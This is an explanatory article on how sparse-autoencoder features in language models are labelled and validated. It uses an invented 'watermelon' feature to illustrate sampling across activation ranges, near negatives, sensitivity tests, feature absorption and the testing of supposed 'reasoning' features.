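# Operational definitions for learned features: examples, counterexamples and detection probes

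## What a feature is and what makes its definition operational

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Much of the work consists of finding features. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network whose level of activity researchers take to track some property of the input, such as Arabic script or a mention of coffee. A person or, more often now, a language model then labels the feature with a word, phrase or sentence that describes it. Other people can search for features by label, build monitors on them and use them as evidence about what the model is doing, but to do so they need to know when each label applies. An operational definition is a label together with the examples, counterexamples and tests that determine when it applies.

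### Numbers, directions and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, which is the model's internal state at that point. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worked with a very small model and focused on a list of 512 numbers, one for each artificial neuron in a layer.

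A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper. A list of 512 numbers is also an arrow, in a 512-dimensional space where the same arithmetic holds. A direction is an arrow of length one. Multiplying a state and a direction entry by entry and adding the results gives how far the state points along the direction. The state (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The state (4, −3) is just as long, but with the same direction it gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. In the simplest case, this number is the feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature responds at one point of an input.

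Features are sought in directions rather than single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them. Spaces with many dimensions have room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a large network could do the same on a far greater scale.

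A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. It takes the internal state x and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a direction, and each f is the activation of that feature on this input. An encoder with its own weights computes the activations from the state and sets negative results to zero. A decoder stores the directions and adds them up, weighted by the activations, to rebuild the state. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt state and the original while penalising the sum of the activations, and the penalty leaves only a few features active on any one token. Bricken and colleagues ran this on 8 billion samples and split the same 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, depending on the dictionary size they chose.

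The method needs only unlabelled activations, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out, so researchers don't specify which words or categories the features should represent. They pick the layer, the text, the penalty and the dictionary size, and training produces a long list of numbered directions without names.

### How a feature gets its name

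The lists of features are too long for anyone to read through, so the naming is automated as well, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. To name a feature, a program runs the model over a large body of text, collects passages that activate the feature strongly, and asks a second language model what they have in common. It stores the answer as the feature's label. Many pipelines add an explanation score, which measures how well a reader can predict the feature's activity from the label.

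A hypothetical dictionary feature has its twenty strongest activations on a recipe for watermelon and feta salad, a growers' guide, a picnic scene in a novel, a news item about a record-breaking fruit, and sixteen similar passages. The labelling model outputs "watermelon", and the database stores that word as the feature's label.

That is a sensible guess, but it is based on twenty passages that the program selected because the feature was strongest in them. As Ronge and colleagues note, a label made this way is based entirely on activations over text samples and provides no evidence about how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

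### Concept, direction and words

The stored label links a concept in the world (the fruit), a direction in the model (the list of numbers filed under 4,117) and some words ("watermelon"). Philosophers of cognitive science call the concept the content of a representation and the direction its vehicle. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that brings this distinction to interpretability, shows researchers using "feature" for both, sometimes within one paper. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues for keeping them apart because what a model represents and which part of it does the representing are separate research questions. The words should be kept separate too, since someone can change them without changing the fruit or the network.

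Any two of the direction, the concept and the label can fail to match. Suppose feature 4,117 is also active, at lower levels, on "watermark", "watercolour" and "waterlogged", but not on *sandía*, the Spanish for watermelon. The concept and the label are both clear, but the direction follows the letters "water" instead of the concept. Ronge and colleagues found a real case like this when they tested features of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the "coff" of "coffin". Another feature, eleven layers earlier in the same model, was labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" and did respond to coffee in English, German and Japanese. A user who had only the two labels could not have told which feature to trust.

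Suppose instead that feature 4,117 is active on all kinds of melon, but the top passages happened to mention only one. The direction tracks a coherent concept, but the label misnames it. Changing the label to "melons" fixes this error, whereas no change of label would make a letter-string detector detect fruit. Ronge and colleagues also report a possible example of this kind of error. A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was just as active on the exposure setting of a camera, so "the word 'exposure'" would have been a better label.

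The remaining mismatch is between the words and the concept, and it can arise even when the direction works as expected. If two people test the label on a passage about watermelon-flavoured chewing gum, which may contain no fruit, one might mark the concept as present and the other as absent. Neither has made a mistake, but they will report different error rates for the same feature.

A bad result alone does not show which pair fails to match. Ronge and colleagues ask whether the "exposure" feature bundles several human concepts, whether its automatic description was wrong, or whether their attempt to steer the model with it failed. They leave the question open. Answering it requires a statement of what using the label commits someone to, and scientists have argued about such statements for a century.

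### Definition by operations

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. He concluded in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) illustrates this with his favourite example, length. We measure the distance to a goal post with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light. These are different operations, so strictly they define different concepts and should have different names. Bridgman allowed a shared name if the two methods agreed wherever both could be used, but only as a convenience.

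Applied to features, this would be simple. "Watermelon" would mean running the text through this model, reading the activation of feature 4,117, and comparing it with a fixed threshold.

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that if each test defined its own concept, concepts would multiply without end, and scientists would lose the simple, unified account they seek. The objection applies to learned features. Tests on English text, Spanish text and photographs would define three different watermelon concepts, and success on one test would give no reason to expect success on the others.

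A more serious objection to a label is that if a measuring method defines the concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the method is valid, because the definition makes it valid. A watermelon feature defined as whatever makes 4,117 active can never be wrong, and it tells a reader nothing about watermelons. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, says a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information for its task, and if the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input. The watermelon definition fails the third condition.

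Bridgman later conceded that his formula went too far. Later psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional, partial statements of which observations they would count as signs of what they were studying. This weaker sense of the term is the useful one for features.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how several tests can bear on one construct, an attribute such as anxiety that nobody observes directly but that researchers assume shows up in test results. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it with other constructs and, at some point, with observations. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways, because one theory ties both measurements to the same quantity. A new test can therefore add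 another link between an existing construct and observations without creating a new construct.

In their worked example, suppose scores on a test correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test could measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at .55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and at .68 with an established anxiety scale. They show almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which should be related to ambition. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they rule out ambition as the explanation. For feature 4,117, the equivalent evidence would be that it activates on the fruit in English, in Spanish and in a description that avoids its name, but not on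 watercolours or cantaloupes.

Cronbach and Meehl admit a weakness in this approach. When two tests disagree, the results don't show whether the fault lies in one test, the other or the construct, so the researcher has some freedom in deciding what to revise. When a network has few connections, the meaning of the construct stays very loose. A newly labelled SAE feature is an extreme case, because it is connected only to its own top passages. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), which applies the same idea to tests of AI ability, says the main difficulty is building the network, especially for something as complex as reasoning. A network for "watermelon" is much easier to build than one for reasoning, but a network for "deception" probably isn't.

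### When a label is only a narrative

Revising a label becomes a problem when its defender does it after every result. Suppose feature 4,117, labelled "watermelon", turns out to be active on a description of a swimming pool in August. The defender widens the label to "watermelon and its summer associations". When the feature is also active on "watercolour", the defender says the model evidently relates the two words. When it is inactive on *sandía*, the defender concludes that it must be the English watermelon feature. A label defended this way is only a narrative, because each repair fits the cases already seen and no passage anyone could write would count against the label.

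Cronbach and Meehl saw the same habit in psychologists who offered elaborate reasoning in place of a test. "Rationalization is not construct validation", they wrote, and they held that nobody can maintain a claim against repeated negative results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes how the habit reinforces itself in SAE research. The choice of data biases the dictionary, people read too much into the features when they label them, strong claims pass weak validation, and those claims influence which data researchers choose next.

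The label "watermelon" becomes a testable claim when someone writes down what it predicts before looking at the activations. For example, they might predict that feature 4,117 will exceed an activation of 2 on at least 90% of passages about the fruit, in English or Spanish, and on fewer than 1% of passages about other melons, watercolours or swimming pools. (The feature and the numbers are invented.) The label can still be revised afterwards, but the revised label needs to be tested on fresh passages.

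Bricken and colleagues came close to this standard early on, with a feature they took to represent Arabic script. Arabic script occupies known blocks of Unicode, so a program could score how likely each token was to be Arabic without using the feature. Arabic tokens made up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. The feature also missed some Arabic text: in a random sample, it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", where another feature was active instead.

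So "Arabic script" is a good label for strong activations, a poor one for weak ones, and wrong about a very common prefix. The label alone would not have shown any of this. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked features that were easy to check, and that a simple test for, say, text about fantasy games would be hard to write. Most concepts that people care about are also hard to test for, because they can't be identified by something as simple as a Unicode block.

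### What "feature" has to mean

How much evidence a label needs also depends on what its user means by "feature", and researchers have never agreed on a definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three without firmly committing to any. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". It could be a property that humans understand, but that would exclude properties a network discovers before people do. They preferred the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they called it slightly circular. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use the word for single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits, and that each use has its own assumptions.

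Ronge and colleagues use "feature" as a technical term for a unit in an SAE. Under that definition, unit 4,117 is a feature whatever it does, and an accurate description of when it is active would satisfy most users. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in the space of internal states whose activation is both "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. An SAE unit that tracked watermelons perfectly but changed nothing in the model's output would not qualify, so a feature's label would need evidence from interventions. If a feature is something that large networks reliably form, the label needs evidence from other networks too. Bricken and colleagues looked in a second model, trained from a different random start, and found a feature whose activity correlated at .91 with that of their Arabic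 feature.

In the broad sense, a feature is a direction or unit that researchers *take* to track a property. This definition has the advantage of not assuming that the feature does track it. It is also compatible with two cautions from Barez and colleagues. A network may use concepts for which people have no name, so some features may have no good label. And a direction that does track a concept may be only one of several places where the model represents it, so the model may still represent the concept when that feature is inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, adds that describing a feature does not establish a natural mechanism of the model's computation.

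### The parts of a definition

For feature 4,117, a definition that other people could use would contain:

- positive examples, meaning inputs on which watermelon is present and the feature should be active, chosen more widely than the top twenty;
- counterexamples, which contradict the label because the feature is active without watermelon or silent in its presence, and near negatives such as a passage about cantaloupe, which resemble the positive examples but lack the concept;
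- a detection probe, which is a classifier on the model's internal state with a fixed threshold, reported with its sensitivity (the share of watermelon passages it catches) and its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct);
- evidence that the word "watermelon" itself helps a reader predict the feature's activity;
- evidence about the feature's effect on the model, often from steering, which means adding or removing the direction while the model runs;
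- proof that a person or another model can learn the concept from the definition and then sort new passages correctly, chewing gum included;
- a record of the model, layer and dictionary for which all of this holds, and of what would make it lapse.

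## Positive examples and what they leave out

Naming a feature from its strongest activations is a practice older than language models. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a version from 2009, in which Dumitru Erhan computed the image that made a given neuron respond most strongly. Later researchers searched real images and text for the strongest responses. Examples that activate a feature strongly are easy to find and tend to look alike, which makes the feature easy to name, but they show only a small and unrepresentative part of what it does.

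### Sampling the whole range

Suppose feature 4,117, the invented "watermelon" feature, is active on 2,000 passages in a corpus. Someone reads them all and counts the ones about the fruit.

| Passages | Activation | About watermelon | What the others mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10 of 10 | – |
| Strongest quarter | 5.0 to 9.8 | 400 of 500 | watercress |
| Second quarter | 3.0 to 5.0 | 150 of 500 | watercolours |
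| Third quarter | 1.5 to 3.0 | 50 of 500 | watermarks |
| Weakest quarter | 0 to 1.5 | 0 of 500 | waterlogged fields |

The label is correct for all ten of the strongest passages, but for only 600 (30%) of the 2,000. A sample of five passages from each quarter would include about six on watermelon and fourteen on other things, and a reader who saw them would probably suggest "words beginning with 'water'" instead. Someone could keep the old label for activations above 5, where it is right 80% of the time, but that would exclude a third of the watermelon passages on which the feature is active. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied had a similar profile.

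Sampling from the whole range also has drawbacks. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares several ways of choosing passages. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature was active on. Random samples from a wider range gave labels that covered more cases but sometimes covered the strongest ones less well. Equal samples from each tenth of the range could produce labels too broad to mean anything.

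A mixture of the strongest passages and passages from across the activation range is a sensible compromise. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model reads up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the range. A second model tests the label on separate articles, using up to 50 active passages from across the range, 50 random inactive ones, and some harder inactive ones on which a similar feature is active. The labelling model can form a hypothesis from the strongest passages and use the others to check whether it is too narrow. If no informative phrase covers both groups, stating the range of activations in which the label holds is better than making the label vaguer.

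### More than one source of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that examples from a single source of text can be badly misleading. They used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one per neuron, and ranked the sentences by the activation of one neuron at a time. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they showed characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have found a convincing label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on the source.

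Neuron 221 was not unusual. The average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Pairs of annotators also read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top activations or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Ten passages with an obvious theme are therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything, since a random direction would probably have produced a theme too.

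The illusion arises partly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset need not resemble those in another. Within a dataset, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. People also see patterns that may not be there, and one annotator reported nearly three times as many per set as another. A few outliers also appeared repeatedly. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all the places in the top tens, although the illusion persisted when the researchers left them out.

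Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test their interpretations on several datasets, and later work has followed this advice in part. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and counts how many of them each neuron's top examples come from. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The count would reveal such a case, but using a mixed collection alone would not.

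van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested the problem directly on SAE features. They compared explanation scores for the same features on the Pile, on C4 (another general web collection), on Wikipedia and on code from GitHub. Average scores changed little, but the ranking of individual features changed a great deal. Some of this may be legitimate, since a feature for a programming term has little to respond to in Wikipedia. That can't explain the difference between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. By one of the scores, the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random selections would.

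Even a new random draw of passages from the same source changed the ranking of the features. On three of the four scores, the top ten features from one draw did not reliably overlap with those from another. The labels stayed similar, at least by automatic measures of text similarity, so this differs somewhat from the BERT illusion. But the evidence for each label depended on which passages the program happened to pick.

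The source text also determines which features have any examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that 15% of the features in one 131,000-feature SAE were never active in 10 million tokens of one web collection. The figure was 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data.

### Testing a feature without its label

Passages collected because a feature is active on them can't show where it should have been active but wasn't, however widely someone samples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for these gaps by having a language model write new passages.

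They first ran 2 million tokens of text through the model under study and collected 15 snippets for each feature. Ten contained its strongest activations, and the other five were drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Each snippet contained the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They gave the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked, and asked for new texts that kept what the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. The prompt didn't include a label for the feature. They then ran ten new texts through the original model and measured sensitivity as the fraction that activated the feature.

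Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 features, they dropped those with fewer than 15 activating snippets in the text and those that were active on fewer than 90% of their own snippets after the snippets were cut to length. Of the 2,061 features left, 1,347 had an explanation score of at least 0.9, which means their labels were excellent by the usual standard. Yet 82 of these (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

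Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with real examples for a feature, without knowing where each text came from. These were 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real activating texts and 16 texts written for another feature. Annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, and rated only one failed text "unrelated". The sample is small and at least one annotator was a researcher on the study, but the blinding makes the result fairly convincing.

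A few of the worst sensitivity scores may still be artefacts. Eight features had an explanation score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. For three of these, the generated texts may have failed to activate the feature because they opened with the words that should have activated it, with no context before them.

#### Why leave out the label?

Asking for ten texts that fit the label would have been simpler, but if the feature stayed inactive on them, nobody could tell whether the label or the feature was at fault. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their labels and examples. One feature's label there was about web development instructions, and texts written from that label did not activate the feature. Texts written from a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated it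 strongly, so the feature was fine and the label was much too broad. In another case, the label described third-person singular verbs, while the feature was active on the word "Hates" in film titles.

Tian and colleagues had the same problem in early trials, where adding an automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Running both tests would distinguish a bad label from an unreliable feature. If texts written from the examples activate the feature but texts written from the label don't, the label needs rewriting. If neither set activates it, the feature is probably unreliable even on text like its own examples.

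However, high sensitivity does not show that the label is right. Suppose feature 4,117 detects the letters "water" and all 15 of its snippets are about watermelon. The ten new texts will be about watermelon too, so the feature will be active on all of them and will look like a perfect watermelon feature. The test measures sensitivity to whatever the 15 snippets have in common, which may be much narrower than the concept, so it would be unlikely to reveal that the feature is inactive on *sandía*.

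#### What the filters may hide

The figure of 6% applies only to the one-fifth of sampled features that passed both filters. The filters were reasonable, because a feature that needs a long stretch of earlier text would fail on any short snippet, even if it were reliable in normal use. But they also removed rare features and features that depend heavily on context, which may be among the least reliable. Across 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.830 before the snippet filter and 0.983 after it, and the filter excluded 36% of the features. Some of that gap comes from cutting the text short and some may be real unreliability, but the averages don't show how much each contributes.

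The snippet filter removed a larger share of features from wider SAEs, excluding 51% in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 79% in dictionaries of a million. Average sensitivity among the remaining features also fell, from 0.92–0.94 in the smaller dictionaries to 0.85–0.87 in the larger ones. In a separate set of smaller SAEs, sensitivity declined with width in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues tested. This is awkward because researchers usually widen the dictionary to find more specific concepts.

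Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, point to a different cause in TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only the *k* highest. They paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active. Varying the dictionary width from 3,072 to 12,288 features made little difference to the sensitivity of rare features, but raising *k* from 32 to 128 reduced it from 0.645 to 0.497. Activations close to the cutoff were lost most often, with 94% of the nearest group disappearing under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of the furthest. In one case, a feature fell from 128th, the last place kept, to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content.

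Tian and colleagues found the opposite: sensitivity was slightly higher in SAEs that had more active features. The effect of *k* is still unclear because the two studies used different dictionary sizes and different tests, and Huang and colleagues' result concerns only rare features. The result about the cutoff is more useful for choosing examples, since it suggests that a list of the strongest activations shows the cases where a feature is least likely to fail.

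### When a more specific feature takes over

Some gaps are a predictable result of how SAEs are trained. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B in which feature 6,510 seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most such words, but not on "short". Feature 1,085, which is active on variants of "short", was active instead.

The model still used the information that "short" begins with S. When the researchers removed feature 1,085, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they removed any other feature. They then repeated the test after removing the "begins with S" component from feature 1,085's direction, and the effect was no longer significant. The specific feature had taken over part of the general feature's role, which the researchers call feature absorption.

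Training favors this because the SAE's loss includes a penalty on the sum of its activations. Suppose that "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1. Representing the word with two separate features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Alternatively, the decoder can store both directions under the "short" feature, and the encoder can switch off the "begins with S" feature whenever "short" appears. The rebuilt state is the same, but the penalty is 1.

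Chanin and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Let p be the probability that both concepts are present and q the probability that only the general one is. The average penalty from the two features is then

p(2 − δ) + q.

Whenever p is above zero, more absorption means a lower penalty. In their toy experiment, p was 0.05 and q was 0.20, so complete absorption would reduce the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. (The proof allows the combined direction to be longer than one. If its length stays at one, the cost of representing "short" is √2, about 1.41, which is still less than 2.)

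The proof compares only solutions of this form, and it assumes that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. The toy experiment shows that training does find such solutions. A small SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed version when one occurred only alongside another.

Absorption can also be partial. In an experiment where the general concept varied in strength, its feature had an activation of 1.00 when the concept occurred alone and 0.22 when the specific concept was present too. A weak activation can therefore be a full instance of the concept that another feature mostly represents, rather than noise or a borderline case, which is another reason to sample from the whole range.

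They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it requires the general feature to be completely inactive and a single other feature to be clearly responsible. However, their evidence from language models covers only first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

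If the same thing happens with meanings, a "fruit" feature might be inactive on watermelon because the dictionary also contains feature 4,117. The fruit feature's strongest examples would include many apples and pears, and nothing in them would suggest a gap. To find the gap, someone would have to list fruits without looking at the activations and then test each one.

Absorption is unlikely to explain every missing activation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared which features were active on a noun before and after adding one to five adjectives. Typically 20% to 60% of the original features were no longer active, even though, as the paper points out, a yellow shovel is still a shovel. SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed broadly the same trends. Some of the lost features may never have tracked the object, so these figures aren't error rates for labels,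 but they are a good reason to vary the words around a concept as well as the words for it.

### How many examples, and from where

There is no established number of passages to use per feature. Tian and colleagues used 15, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 30, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses 40. The strength of the evidence also depends on how the passages were chosen. If ten random passages contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 passages the limit is about 10%, and with 50 it is about 6%. The ten passages with the strongest activations put no such limit on the failure rate, because they are not a random sample.

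One prediction for feature 4,117 was that it would activate above 2 on at least 90% of passages about watermelon. It would support this prediction if the feature did so on all of 30 random watermelon passages, or on at least 49 of 50.

A definition should therefore include two sets of positive examples. One set shows where the label came from. It could contain the ten passages with the strongest activations and five from each quarter of the activation range, drawn separately from each of at least two kinds of text, such as web pages and novels. That makes at least 60 passages, including any that don't fit the label.

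The other set tests whether the feature is active when it should be. It needs about 50 passages on the concept from each kind of text, drawn at random by someone who has not seen the activations. The tester should also add some difficult cases, such as *sandía*, a description that avoids the fruit's name, and familiar varieties that might have features of their own, and report the results for these separately because they are not a random sample.

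The definition should list all the passages, including those on which the feature was inactive. It should also give the source of the text, the selection method and the number of independent draws, all of which van der Ben and colleagues include in their reporting checklist. The number of draws matters because a good result from a single draw may be partly due to luck.

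## Counterexamples that can refute a label

A counterexample to a label can be a false positive, where the feature is active but the concept is absent, or a false negative, where the feature is inactive but the concept is present.

False positives and false negatives can each come from a problem with the label or with the feature. A false positive can occur because the label is too narrow or, as with "watercolours", because the feature responds to spelling. A false negative can occur because the label is too broad, as when someone labels a watermelon feature "fruit" and it doesn't activate on apples. It can also come from a gap in the feature, for example where a more specific feature has taken over part of its role. A list of the passages is more useful than a count because what they have in common often indicates what to fix.

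### Why random passages let a broad label pass

A test can find counterexamples only among the passages it includes. Explanation scores often use two groups of passages, those on which the feature is active and random ones on which it is not. A reader, usually a language model, sees the label and predicts which group each passage belongs to.

Suppose feature 4,117 tracked watermelon perfectly but had the label "fruit". In an invented corpus, 1% of passages mention fruit and 0.05% mention watermelon, so the feature is inactive on 95% of the fruit passages. The test has 50 active passages, all about watermelon, and 50 random inactive ones. A reader with the label "fruit" gets the active passages right, because watermelon is a fruit, and nearly all the inactive ones right, because hardly any of them mention fruit. There is a 62% chance that none do, in which case "fruit" gets a perfect score.

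The result changes if the test also has 50 inactive passages about other fruit, ten of them about other melons:

| Label | Correct on watermelon (of 50) | Correct on random text (of 50) | Correct on other fruit (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "watermelon" | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "melons" | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| "fruit" | 50 | usually 49 or 50 | 0 |

The passages about other fruit are near negatives for the label "watermelon" but counterexamples to "fruit", because they are about fruit and don't activate the feature. Near negatives rule out another label only if it applies to some of them. Without the ten melon passages, for example, "melons" would also have had a perfect score.

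*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" still got a high explanation score, because the scoring method depended mostly on whether the label covered the feature's activations. According to the paper, this kind of failure becomes more severe as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

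Labels often fail on inspection. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a manual check of the labels that Delphi, a widely used labelling program, gave to the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma 2. The check found that 38% of the labels failed in recognisable ways, such as being too broad.

### Finding near negatives and revising the label

A researcher can write near negatives by keeping one property of the positive examples and changing the rest. For a feature labelled "watermelon", these could be passages about cantaloupes (the same kind of fruit), watercolours (the same first letters) and picnics without fruit (the same setting). The three groups test the rival labels "melons", "words beginning with 'water'" and "summer outings". If the feature is inactive on a group, that group's rival label is probably wrong.

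This works only for rivals that someone has thought of, and nobody can do it by hand for a whole dictionary. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) automate the choice by searching for negative sentences that are similar to the positive ones, so a label has to draw a finer distinction to score well. One way to measure similarity is to convert each sentence into a list of numbers and compare the directions of the lists. For feature 4,117, such a search would return sentences about cantaloupe or fruit salad instead of tax law.

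Automatic near negatives need some checking. A sentence that closely resembles a watermelon passage may well mention watermelon. If the feature is inactive on it, the sentence is a false negative, but the scoring program will treat it as an ordinary negative. A reader with the correct label will predict activity and lose a point, which lowers the label's score even though the fault is in the feature. Someone should read at least a sample of the near negatives and mark whether the concept is present.

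Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also divide each label into components, because a single phrase for a feature that responds to several unrelated things tends to be too broad. For feature 4,117, the components might be "watermelon" and "other words beginning with 'water'". They then refine labels by searching a tree of alternatives. A search could start from "fruit", find that the feature does not activate on apples, and branch into "melons", "watermelon" and "large fruit". It would test each branch and continue from the best ones, so one bad revision would not spoil the result. They report that both changes improved label quality. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach, in which an AI agent proposes several explanations for each feature and designs tests to choose between them.

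In a search over many labels, one can come out on top by luck. Suppose that twenty candidate labels each predict a feature correctly on 80% of passages, with independent errors. On a test of 50 passages, the best of the twenty will typically get about 45 right, or 90%. Testing the winning label fairly therefore requires passages, including near negatives, that were not used in the search.

Revising a label also can't repair a bad feature. The LessWrong post reports weak evidence that label quality has a ceiling, and suggests that this ceiling may be due to the quality of the SAE features rather than the method used to explain them.

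### The case of "reasoning" features

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Several studies have looked for features behind this behaviour by running a model on written-out reasoning and on text without it, then labelling features "reasoning" if they were much more active on the reasoning. But written-out reasoning also has a distinct style, full of phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider", so a feature that detects only those phrases will also be much more active on it.

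Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features deserve the label. They began with a definition in three parts:

- **Specificity:** the feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **No spurious correlation:** the feature is not active on text without reasoning that merely contains typical phrases, such as "therefore".
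- **Stability under paraphrase:** the feature's activation changes little when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different tone, vocabulary or style but keeps the logic.

The spurious-correlation condition rules out false positives on near negatives, and the paraphrase condition rules out false negatives. Comparing reasoning with ordinary text tests only specificity.

To find candidates, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text from the Pile, each up to 64 tokens long. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage and compared the two sets with Cohen's d:

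d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A d of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d. The reasoning came either from difficult mathematics problems or from questions on many subjects. The main experiments used two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The average d of the top 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, which by convention is a medium to large effect.

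Even so, these candidates were weak detectors. In one configuration, the selected features had an average d of 0.83. On average, a random reasoning passage activated them more strongly than a random passage of other text only 67% of the time (chance would be 50%). A feature like this barely counts as "reliably" active on reasoning.

The candidates also depended heavily on the source of the reasoning. In the six Gemma 3 comparisons, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. Two random selections of 100 from the 16,384 features would share far fewer, but a general reasoning feature should appear on both lists.

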